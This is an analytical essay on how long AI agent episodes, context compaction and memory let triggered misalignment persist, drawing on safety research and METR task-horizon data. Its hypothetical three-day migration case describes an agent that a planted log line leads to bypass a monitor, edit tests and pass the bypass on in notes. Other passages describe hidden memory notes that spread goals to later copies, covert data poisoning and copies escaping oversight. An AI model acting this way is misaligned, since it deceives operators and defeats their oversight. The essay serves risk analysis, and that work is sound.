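# Longer AI agent episodes and the difference between transient and persistent misalignment

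## What an episode is, and why its end was expected to limit misalignment

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developer or user would reject. A language model can have a bad tendency in its weights, the billions of numbers set by training, in which case every copy of the model has it too. But a model that behaves well almost everywhere can also go wrong temporarily because of something in the text it is working from, such as a planted instruction or a role it has slipped into. This second kind of failure was usually expected to do limited harm because it ends when the conversation ends. That was reasonable while conversations were short, but language models now also work as agents on jobs that run for hours or days, so a failure that ends with the job may still last a long time.

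### How an agent runs

An agent is a language model together with a program, called a harness, that lets the model act. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, which may take hundreds of calls.

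The cycle changes the prompt but not the model's weights, θ. At step t, the model draws its next action aₜ from a probability distribution p(a | cₜ; θ), where cₜ is the text in the prompt. The tools return an observation oₜ, and the next prompt is cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ, oₜ). Codex sends the full history with every request and does not rely on the server to keep the conversation, so any difference between the agent at minute one and at hour ten is in that text or in the files and systems the agent has altered.

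A model's context window limits how much text it can take into account at one time. The limit is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words) and covers the model's output as well as its input. Tool results, reasoning and messages all accumulate in the window (He, 2026, *Context engineering*). According to *Beyond Compaction* (2026), if nobody intervenes when the window fills, the run either stops or starts silently losing its oldest content.

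The common remedy is compaction, which replaces a full context with a summary so that the same run can continue. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both use it. *Slipstream* (2026) calls compaction a routine part of long runs and reports that many systems start it well before the window is full. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reprints the instruction from Codex's command-line tool, which tells the model to write a "handoff summary for another LLM that will resume the task", with progress and decisions so far, constraints, user preferences, next steps and any critical data. In the new context, a fixed preface introduces the summary as the work of another language model.

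In *RECAP* (2026), a paper on training agents to work through compaction, the new context holds the original task prompt, the summary and the last k steps, with k = 1 in the experiments. Compaction discards everything else, including the previous summary. In the notation above, c shrinks to c′ = (task prompt, summary of c, last step), and the loop restarts from c′ with the same θ. The agent then works from the summary, in the words of *Slipstream*, "as if it were the trajectory itself". A person checking what was carried over may not have a readable summary. Codex, for example, now uses a compaction service that, according to Bolin, returns an opaque encrypted item.

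An episode is one deployed run of an agent, from its first instruction until it finishes or someone stops it, however many context windows it fills. Engineers also call this a "session", "run" or "thread". People who train models use "episode" for the span of behaviour that training rewards as a unit, which may differ in length from a deployed run. The context window does not firmly limit an episode's length. *Beyond Compaction* reports a single session of 89 consecutive tasks and 80 million tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy compared with running each task in its own session, though its method discards old material by rule and writes no summaries.

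### Triggers and misaligned states

A misaligned state is a period in which something in an agent's context, called the trigger, causes it to pursue ends its developer or user would reject. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, similarly define a misaligned agent as one pursuing a goal that its operator or user did not request and would not endorse. An agent that deletes a folder to hide a failed test is in a misaligned state, but one that deletes the wrong folder because it misread a path has only made a mistake.

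Sometimes the trigger is a persona. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity along a line from their default assistant character towards other characters. Qwen 3 32B, an open model, held 100 conversations in each of several subject areas, with GPT-5 playing the user. It stayed within the assistant range when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted far outside it when the user worked through emotional troubles or discussed the philosophy of AI self-awareness, even though nobody was trying to make it misbehave. Such drift takes the model away from the character its developer intended, though it is not yet misalignment.

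A jailbreak is a deliberate attempt to get a model past its developer's limits. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 describes one kind, in which a customer submits a fake conversation history that shows the model already helping with some misuse, hoping it will continue. Opus 4.6 was still vulnerable to this, though less than other models.

In a prompt injection, someone other than the user can plant instructions in material the agent will read while working, such as a web page or a code file. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design in which code the model wrote ran in the same container as access credentials. An injection only had to get the agent to read its own environment, and the attacker could then use the stolen credentials to start new, unrestricted sessions.

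In each case the trigger is in the context and the susceptibility is in the weights, so the same poisoned web page could cause the same state in a thousand separate episodes. That would be a serious problem, but it would be recurrence rather than persistence, because each episode is affected only if it encounters the page itself.

### Transient and persistent misalignment

Transient misalignment lasts no longer than the context or episode that triggered it. Persistent misalignment is present across episodes, for example because it is in the weights or in stored memory.

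Anthropic's risk reports make a similar distinction, between coherent misaligned goals and context-dependent misalignment. In its February report, Anthropic ruled out dangerous coherent goals in Opus 4.6 with "high but not perfect confidence", but assumed that rare, undiscovered forms of context-dependent misalignment might well exist. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published that April for the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, explains why such misalignment seemed tolerable. The company saw no reason to expect it to be "coherent, consistent across contexts, strategic or covert", and so did not expect it to cause significant harm at current levels of capability. The one exception was a context that happens both to trigger the bad behaviour and to offer a good opportunity for it, which Anthropic expected to be rare.

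The end of an episode was expected to limit misalignment because the model's weights don't change during the episode. If the model becomes misaligned, discarding the context leaves the same model that passed its tests. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* considers the objection that current models are "in some sense stateless", with access only to their current input. It answers that control of the input may be enough to spread misalignment, and that agents can affect one another's input through shared code, memory files and the internet.

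A new episode also starts clean. The harness builds the prompt from the standing instructions and a new request, and yesterday's conversation is absent unless somebody has arranged for it to be there. In 2025 this was close to the whole truth about agents. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, a post from that year which warned that stored memories could shift a system's values, knew of no agent with the kind of self-directed long-term memory it was worried about. (It did mention anecdotes of values shifting within a single long conversation, where the chat history served as memory enough.)

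Short episodes also leave little time for serious sabotage, which takes preparation. An agent has to find access, learn where the defences are, and perhaps wait for an opening. It cannot carry out a plan that needs weeks in a ten-minute chat, and the next chat begins without the plan.

These reasons are not equally strong. An ordinary deployed agent's weights do not change, but this only affects what happens after the episode and does not limit what the agent does during it. The clean start is an engineering choice, which a developer can undo by adding a memory store. The argument from time depends on how long an episode lasts, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) already describes models whose actions may unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks".

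### Three endings

People who say that such misalignment "ends with the conversation" may mean the end of a context window, an episode, or a deployment, which is the whole period for which an operator keeps a model in service. The distinction hardly matters for a short chat. The chat never fills its context window, so the window and the episode end together, and if every chat starts clean, the number of other chats in the deployment makes little difference to any one of them. The distinction matters more for a long-running agent, whose context window, episode and deployment end at different times.

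A long job continues after a context window ends. Under the heading "The session is not Claude's context window", Anthropic's account of its hosted agents describes a log of everything that happened, which is kept outside the window and which the harness can partly fetch back. At compaction, when a summary replaces earlier context, the triggering text may well drop out, but the task, files, permissions and running programs remain. Whether the misaligned state also drops out depends on what the summary contains. Anthropic's April update treats compaction as a partial barrier because it expects deployment constraints to limit how much triggering material, or how complex a plan, can pass through without a monitor or a person noticing. *Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals* is less reassuring. It suggests thinking of misalignment as a state that one model can pass to another,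 including through compaction summaries.

When an episode ends, its context is lost, but the agent's code changes, messages and files remain, as does its memory store if it has one. In experiments by Das and colleagues, a first agent is made misaligned through its instructions but lacks the tool or permission its goal requires. A second agent starts with a neutral prompt and an unrelated task, and inherits only the first agent's stored notes, not its context. In some runs, the second agent carries out the first agent's goal, so misalignment that began in one context has become persistent without any change to the weights.

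Misalignment in the weights normally lasts until the end of the deployment, when the operator withdraws or replaces the model. Goals in stored text can last longer, since notes can remain after the model that wrote them is gone, and Das and colleagues found that weaker models could pass goals on to more capable ones. Misalignment can also spread between episodes of one deployment. Redwood Research gives the example of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which for a period often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X.

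### One trigger in a chat and in a three-day job

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a software company opens a chat with an AI agent to ask about a failing build and pastes in a log in the fifth minute. Somebody has planted a line in the log claiming that the company's monitoring service corrupts builds and that AI assistants must keep their work out of its reach. The agent takes the line as an instruction and from then on treats the monitor as something to get around, which neither the company nor the engineer would accept.

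The chat has five minutes left. The agent has no tools, so it can only write, and it recommends switching the monitor off. The engineer might follow this advice, which would cause real harm. But she reads every message and has to carry out each step herself, and the misaligned state ends when she closes the chat at minute ten. Her next chat starts from the standard prompt.

The same model might instead come across the same log in the fifth minute of a three-day job, moving a large codebase to a new version of a library. This time it has a command line, write access to the code and permission to start test runs. It begins on Monday morning, and nobody plans to check on it before Thursday. It has 4,315 minutes left, 863 times the five minutes left in the chat. If its context fills every two hours, it will go through about 35 compactions before the job ends.

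At minute twenty, the agent edits a test script so that its output no longer reaches the monitor. The edit is small and easy to undo. Two hours in, the first compaction removes the log from the context. The summary may leave out what happened with the monitor. In that case, the original task is at the top of a nearly empty context, and the agent continues working on the library. This would count as recovery, although the altered script is still in place. Or the summary may list, among the key decisions, that test runs bypass the monitoring service because it corrupts builds. That claim is false, but it reads like a settled fact about the project because its source is no longer in the context.

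Suppose it goes the second way. On Tuesday the agent runs into an access check that depends on the monitor, and it has all afternoon to try ways past it. On Wednesday night it includes the bypass in its maintenance notes for the next agent to maintain the code. By Thursday the job is done, the context is gone, and the weights haven't changed since Monday. The misalignment was transient unless the next agent follows the notes and uses the bypass.

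A real agent might never get that far. Nearly everything it read after minute five would be about library versions, so the planted line could stop influencing it within the hour. A colleague might also check on the agent on Monday evening. As in any such episode, the extra time, here 4,310 minutes, matters only if the state lasts into it and the agent has the means to use it.

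## The theory of how episode length affects a misaligned state

How much a misaligned agent gains from extra time depends partly on its goals, which are the subject of most of the published theory. That theory is often about training, so "episode" usually means a training episode, not a deployed run.

### Goals within and beyond a training episode

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether a model might behave well in training only to gain power later, which he calls scheming. A schemer needs a goal that extends past the end of the training episode, since otherwise it would gain nothing by waiting. Carlsmith therefore defines the training episode as the period over which training directly punishes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If a model acts on Monday and the resulting update to its weights depends on what has happened by Friday, the episode runs to Friday,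 and nothing that happens the following week can affect that update.

Developers can misjudge where this period ends. In a game Carlsmith describes, each day an agent either takes 1 point of reward for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. Someone who treats each day as an episode would expect the agent to take the point, and simple agents trained with policy gradients, a standard method, do so. But Krueger and colleagues (2020) found that with Q-learning, another common method, some agents gave the points away almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm ignored rewards from later days.

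Models are easier to manage when their goals don't extend past the end of the training episode. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model can hack a certain computer and make a blue banana appear on its screen. A model that cares only about reward in this episode has no reason to hide the skill, but a schemer, whose goals extend past the episode, might fail on purpose to hide what it can do.

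This advantage shrinks as training episodes get longer. Carlsmith points out that if episodes last a month, a model that cares only about reward has a reason to support any attempt to seize control of the reward process that would increase its reward within the month. It may also have a reason to hide its aims, because people who discovered them might shut it down before the month ended. Such a model would look much like a schemer for most of the episode, although it cares about reward only until the episode ends.

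It is less clear whether month-long training would also produce goals that outlast the month. Carlsmith's main argument against this applies equally to five-minute and month-long episodes. No update can depend on what happens after the episode, and training penalises a model that gives up reward during the episode for something after it, though this penalty disappears if the model is already seeking reward as a strategy. He still thinks longer episodes raise the probability "at least somewhat", because long tasks give a model practice in reasoning about distant consequences, which would also help it pursue longer-term goals. He also has an intuition, which he admits he can't justify, that a model used to caring about the next year will come to care about the indefinite future more readily than one used to caring about the next five minutes.

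Short training episodes don't guarantee short-term goals. A developer who wants an agent to maximise a company's profit over the next year can't wait a year for each result, but can reward actions that look likely to raise profit a year from now. If this works, the developer has deliberately created a goal that extends far beyond the training episode. Because nobody has seen the actions' real consequences, it is hard to tell whether the model learned the intended long-term goal or a similar one with harmful side effects.

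All of this concerns goals in the weights, which would be persistent misalignment. In a transient state, the goal can come from the context, and a planted instruction can set a goal with any deadline or none. Training still matters here because a model that has learned to plan month-long projects can probably apply that skill to any goal it picks up from a poisoned web page.

### What a week of training would teach

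Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, is less worried about long-term goals. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, published in June 2026, he accepted that developers could easily train models to be deceptive by accident. But he did not expect them to run reinforcement learning (training by reward) over stretches of a year, though they might do so "over a week or a month at most". The default prediction, he argued, should then be a model that cheats when it can to get a high score by the end of the week. Taking over the world, he said, would make sense only as a step towards a much longer-term goal.

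Wiblin, the programme's host, paraphrases this in the show notes as "we're running it over a week at most", which sounds like a description of current practice. In the transcript, it is a loose forecast with an upper figure of a month. The difference matters because, on Carlsmith's account, a model that wants a high score at the end of a month has up to four times as long in which concealment could help it.

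Shah also thinks most reported examples of scheming don't resemble the real danger, which would be a competent system pursuing an ambitious misaligned goal. Some look to him more like a model playing a not very capable evil AI from science fiction. He grants that deception learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones. He knows of no argument that rules this out, and says only that we shouldn't expect it by default.

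His argument seems to be a good reason not to expect training to produce a model bent on takeover. It is less reassuring about transient states, in which an agent can do serious damage while pursuing a modest aim. The agent in the three-day migration gets around the company's monitor to finish the job by Thursday, and a model trained only on week-long tasks could do that. Episodes in deployment can also run longer than those in training. If an agent trained on tasks of up to a week is left running for three weeks, its behaviour in the third week depends on how its training generalises.

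### Goals that carry on after an episode

In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen argues that the end of an episode may be the wrong boundary to rely on, because misaligned values could spread memetically, passing from one running copy of a model to another as ideas pass between people. Suppose a few copies out of many thousands pick up various misaligned goals. A copy that only wants to finish its own task has no reason to influence later copies, but a copy with a long-term goal does, because later copies could work towards it too. The goals most likely to spread are therefore long-term ones that involve gaining influence, and many of those are dangerous.

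In Mallen's example, a model sometimes notices that it dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. Usually it does something trivial, such as replacing filler text with more pleasant filler. Occasionally it writes a prominent note in a memory store that humans can't read, encouraging later copies to care about the subject. It keeps this secret because it expects the developer to object to the cost. Over many rounds of notes, the concern might grow strong enough to motivate covertly poisoning the training data of future models, even if no single episode contained the whole plan.

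Mallen's later post on deployment-time spread adds more direct routes. A copy working inside an AI company might start further copies outside the company's oversight, then alter memory files, standing instructions or the servers that run the model. He thinks this could become possible at lower capability than scheming learned in training. A schemer from training has to get through most of the developer's tests undetected, whereas a goal that appears only in rare deployment conditions may never have come up in a test.

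Several of the good replies are Mallen's own. In the earlier post, he calls the risk speculative and says he knows of no clear example. In the later one, he considers serious spread "still quite unlikely right now" because current models are unreliable, poor at stealth and poor at long-term planning. Anthropic gave a similar reason for not worrying about Claude Mythos Preview, and Mallen largely agrees, though he expects the reason to stop holding soon. A developer can also nearly always reset the model, clear its memory and ask a clean copy to look for signs of spread. But someone first has to suspect a problem, and a company will give up a memory store more willingly than a codebase its agents have spent months building.

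The argument about motives also covers only some misaligned states. Slipping into a strange persona, or wrongly believing that a monitor corrupts builds, doesn't in itself make an agent want to recruit successors. The agent may still pass the problem on by accident, as the migration agent did through its maintenance notes. Das and colleagues showed that notes alone can carry a goal to a second agent.

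Suppose each misaligned episode makes, on average, R later episodes misaligned. If R is below 1, one original case leads on average to 1/(1 − R) cases in total, including itself, which is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the expected number keeps growing until someone intervenes. A longer episode can raise R because the agent has more time to write notes and to find files that other agents read. Episode length can therefore affect how much misalignment persists after an episode, as well as how much occurs during it.

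### A two-state model

These arguments do not quantify the harm within a single episode. The following model does, but only as an illustration. Its rates are invented, and it does not come from a published source.

At any moment the agent is either behaving acceptably or in a misaligned state. It starts out behaving acceptably. Triggers arrive at an average rate of m per hour, recovery happens at a rate of r per hour while the agent is misaligned, and the episode lasts T hours. The probability that the agent is misaligned at time t is

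p(t) = [m / (m + r)] × (1 − e^(−(m + r)t)).

Adding this up over the whole episode gives the expected misaligned time:

mT/(m + r) − m(1 − e^(−(m + r)T))/(m + r)².

Let m be 0.001, or one trigger per thousand hours of work. If the agent never recovers, r is 0. If misaligned states last two hours on average, r is 0.5.

| Length of episode | Expected misaligned time, no recovery | Expected misaligned time, r = 0.5 |
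|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.8 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| 10 hours | 3 minutes | 58 seconds |
| 100 hours | 4.8 hours | 12 minutes |
| 1,000 hours | 368 hours | 2 hours |

In a one-hour episode, recovery has almost no effect on the expected misaligned time, because the episode usually ends before the agent would have recovered. In a 100-hour episode, recovery cuts that time by a factor of about 25.

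Without recovery, an episode ten times as long has roughly a hundred times as much misaligned time. An episode of length T contains about mT triggers, and on average half the episode remains after each one, so the misaligned time is about mT²/2. This approximation works while mT is small but overshoots as mT grows, because it also counts triggers that occur when the agent is already misaligned. For a 1,000-hour episode, it gives 500 misaligned hours, while the true figure is 368.

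With recovery, the total grows roughly in proportion to T once the episode is much longer than a typical spell. The number of spells goes up, but each lasts 1/r on average, here two hours, whether the episode runs for a week or a year. (The end of the episode cuts a few of them short.)

These averages come from a very uneven distribution. In a 100-hour episode without recovery, about 90% of agents never meet a trigger. The other 10% or so are misaligned for an average of 51 hours, so someone who looked at a handful of episodes would probably see nothing wrong.

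In the model, frequent restarts help much less if the agent can recover from misalignment, though they are just as inconvenient. An operator could split 100 hours of work into a hundred one-hour episodes, each with a clean context. Without recovery, this would cut expected misaligned time from 4.8 hours to 3 minutes. With recovery, it would cut it from 12 minutes to about 2.6. Both estimates assume that the restarts are clean, which Mallen questions.

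### Whether the agent can use the time

A misaligned agent that runs for eight hours may still be too incompetent to do much in that time. METR, a research organisation, measures an agent's competence by its 50% task horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the agent completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate success rates on longer tasks from this horizon. If the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by one horizon. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. For a task of length D and a horizon of h, the chance of success is 2^(−D/h).

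Ord's explanation was that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, all of which have to succeed, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes. His model, which assumes a constant failure rate, fitted METR's results fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and the measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes.

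Suppose some piece of sabotage would take a skilled person eight hours. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds 0.4% of the time. An agent with a 16-hour horizon succeeds 71% of the time, about 180 times as often. (Real sabotage is probably harder than METR's tasks, because the agent also has to avoid being noticed.)

The misaligned state also has to last for those eight hours. If r is 0.5, the chance of this is e^(−4), or 1.8%, however capable the agent is. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.007% for the weaker agent and 1.3% for the stronger one. Even an agent that never made a mistake would reach only 1.8%. In this example, once the agent's horizon exceeds about 1.4 hours, the persistence of the state is a tighter limit than the agent's competence. At that horizon, the agent is as likely to recover in any given hour as it is to fail at the task.

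That result is reassuring only if recovery is that quick. If r is 0.05, the average state lasts 20 hours, a state has a 67% chance of lasting eight hours, and the stronger agent's overall chance becomes 47%. The theory doesn't determine r, so its value has to come from experiments on whether agents recover.

### What has happened to the half-life model

Hamilton (2026) tested Ord's assumption of a constant failure rate by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool from the study of survival times that lets the rate change as a task goes on. A shape parameter of 1 means a constant rate, and a lower value means a declining one. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. In February 2026, less than a year after proposing his model, Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, writing that AI agents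 "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". Neither considered the question settled. The Weibull curve fitted about as well as the one METR already used, and Hamilton noted that "human time" in these data is hard to separate from difficulty.

With a shape of 0.6, the chance of completing the eight-hour sabotage task rises from 9% at the shorter horizon to 63% at the longer one, instead of from 0.4% to 71%. Greater competence now multiplies the risk by about seven instead of 180, mainly because the weaker agent has a higher chance of success. Persistence also becomes the limiting factor at a lower level of competence, since even the agent with a one-hour horizon is more likely to complete the sabotage than a state with r = 0.5 is to last eight hours.

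The evidence for a declining rate has since been challenged. METR's suite contains tasks of different lengths and doesn't follow any one task through time. Ord noted in 2025 that if some tasks are harder per minute than others, a constant failure rate on each could look like a declining rate across the suite. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that many of the curves researchers fit to METR's data could come from tasks with constant or even rising failure rates.

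Repeated attempts at the same task offer a way around the problem. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of all eight-hour tasks. Two attempts at the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time if the agent has a 50% chance on every task, but half of the time if it always passes half of the tasks and always fails the rest. METR's data look closer to the second case. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. This suggests that success on any one kind of task drops steeply as the task gets longer, which under Zhao's assumptions means that the failure rate rises over the course of a task.

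Zhao's estimates point to a rising rate for all five of the most capable models in METR's older data release. In the newer release, the result holds for three of the five leading models that allow the more careful comparison, which uses only runs launched at different times. It holds for none of ten in a less strict comparison limited to tasks for which METR had timed people. The analysis also assumes that a four-hour task resembles the first half of an eight-hour one. METR's data can't confirm this, and tasks might get harder faster than they get longer. The result is therefore weak evidence that agents deteriorate as they work, but it is enough to withdraw the claim that they have been shown to improve.

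Studies that vary task length directly can test this better, but they also disagree. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested nine models on generated tasks in more than 10,000 runs. A constant chance of failure per step fit best in 28 of 36 model-task combinations. In the others, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a critical length, and then their performance dropped.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that the success rate of one model, Qwen3 30B, fell faster than a constant failure rate would produce. It went from 75.8% on short tasks to 22.2% on tasks about four times as long, where a constant failure rate would give 33%. The paper's explanation is that agents tend to stick with a wrong tool call or hypothesis once they have made it. But the average across all ten models fell more slowly than a constant failure rate would produce, from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, where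 the same calculation would give about 34%.

The dispute over whether an agent's failure rate declines or rises during a task matters less than it may seem for the overall chance that the agent completes an eight-hour task, because that chance depends on the whole curve. It matters more for an agent already six hours into a plan, which will probably finish if its failure rate declines but may still have the hardest part ahead if the rate rises.

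### Faster agents, stubborn states and quick acts

The sabotage example assumes that eight hours of human work takes the agent eight hours. But Ord states that his half-life is in human time, and agents often work faster than people. If an agent works eight times as fast, the misaligned state has to last only one hour, which has a 61% chance when r = 0.5. For the agent with the 16-hour horizon, this raises the overall chance of successful sabotage from 1.3% to 43%. Of the other changes to the assumptions so far, only slower recovery makes as much difference.

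Carlsmith observes that a model's natural unit of time may be the number of steps it has taken or the amount of text it has processed, so recovery may depend on these rather than on clock time. If an agent recovers because it reads enough ordinary material to dilute the trigger, a faster agent also recovers faster and gets no more done before it recovers. This would be easy to test. Any measured recovery rate is ambiguous unless it is reported with both the number of steps and the hours.

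The constant recovery rate is probably the model's least realistic assumption. Suppose 95% of triggers cause states with r = 0.5 and the other 5% cause permanent states. In a 100-hour episode, the expected misaligned time rises from 12 minutes to about 26, and the permanent states account for more than half of it. The chance that a state lasts at least eight hours rises from 1.8% to 6.7%. Someone who watched only the first few hours of each state would see nearly all of them end and would badly underestimate the long-run risk. The recovery rate might also change during a single state. Each misaligned action stays in the context, where it may make the next one more likely, and a compaction may remove the trigger or preserve it.

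The calculation also multiplies the chance that a state lasts by the chance that the agent succeeds, which assumes that these are independent of each other and of the opportunities available. In Redwood Research's post on deployment-time spread, Mallen suggests that attempts could cluster where they might work, because a misaligned agent with no good opportunity may not try anything. He therefore doubts the argument that triggers and good opportunities would rarely coincide because the agent doesn't choose when a trigger arrives. He adds that an agent whose goal ends with its current task might take more risks, because it can't wait for a better moment. If so, short-lived states would be easier to catch than ambitious ones, and an operator who judged the problem by detected attempts would mostly see clumsy ones.

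Finally, some harm takes almost no time. An agent can delete a backup or send a password to a stranger within a minute of meeting the trigger, and a state with r = 0.5 has a 99% chance of lasting that long. The risk then depends on whether a trigger arrives at all. With m = 0.001, the chance of at least one trigger in 100 hours is 9.5%, whether those hours form one episode or a hundred separate ones, and however quickly the agent would recover afterwards. For this kind of harm, a long episode is therefore no worse than many short ones, unless the long-running agent has been given more access.

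## Measured growth in the length of tasks agents can complete

The sabotage example compared agents with task horizons of one hour and 16 hours. Measured horizons grew by most of that difference in about a year. METR estimated a horizon of about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Both estimates have wide margins of error. They measure how long the tasks take humans, not how long an agent runs, and they come from tidy software tasks that differ from sabotage.

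### How METR measures a horizon

METR introduced the 50% horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). To measure task length, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR tracks its results. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so a task that one person finished in two hours and another in eight counts as a four-hour task. If nobody tried the task or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates the length.

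A model then attempts each task, usually six to eight times. Each attempt ends when the model finishes or reaches a limit on time or tokens. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check suspicious passes and re-score the ones where the agent cheated.

Finally, METR fits a curve of success against task length. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula that simplifies to

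p = 1 / (1 + (D/h)^β),

where D is the length of the task and p is the chance of success. When D equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that best explain the model's passes and fails, and gives less weight to each task that has many close relatives in the suite. The 80% horizon is the length at which p is 0.8, which works out as h × (1/4)^(1/β).

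For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon h is 11 hours 59 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. On that curve, the model has a 56% chance of completing an eight-hour task and a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour one.

An agent that repeats a task usually gets the same result. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again would help only with that last group.

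### From minutes to hours

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the length of tasks that 14 models can complete. The table below shows some of those estimates and two later ones. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
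| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

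The horizon grew about 200-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, in just under three years. Estimates of its current growth rate depend on where the trend line starts and which tasks METR uses. Since 2019, the horizon has doubled every 196 days, or about six and a half months, which METR rounds to seven. Since 2023, it has doubled every 131 days on the new suite and every 165 on the old one. Since 2024, the doubling times are 89 and 109 days, respectively. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold a year, and one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold.

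The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The change of tasks therefore accounts for some of the apparent acceleration, though growth since 2024 looks faster than the long-run trend on either set.

Cotra's forecast shows how hard the trend was to predict. In January 2026 she expected the longest time horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, somewhat above the long-run trend. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours the next month, and by early March she thought her forecast was "much too conservative".

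In March, METR corrected a mistake that had exaggerated growth. Its fitting procedure penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The January values in the table and the doubling times predate the correction. The correction is small, since even a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the fastest of these rates.

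Other checks also leave the growth rate mostly unchanged. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it may rest on one person's attempt or on a guess. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation, and the doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The available data could not be used to test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the longest tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time.

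Equal proportional increases in time horizon may also not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models using a more flexible relation between human time and difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model could therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early growth, from GPT-4 to models just short of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, less impressive than it looks. It doesn't account for the growth from one hour to 12 hours, which is above the two-to-30-minute range and matters more for multi-hour plans.

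Some evidence outside the horizon data also suggests acceleration. METR spent 11 weeks investigating AI development at Anthropic and reported in November 2026 that the benchmark scores of the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for that figure. The scores are on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, so they don't convert into hours of work.

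### Why the latest readings are unreliable

METR has few tasks that the best models can't do. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. None was longer than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even this enlarged suite "nearly saturated". When a model passes most of the long tasks, there is little data on the task length at which its success rate falls below half, so the estimate of that length depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

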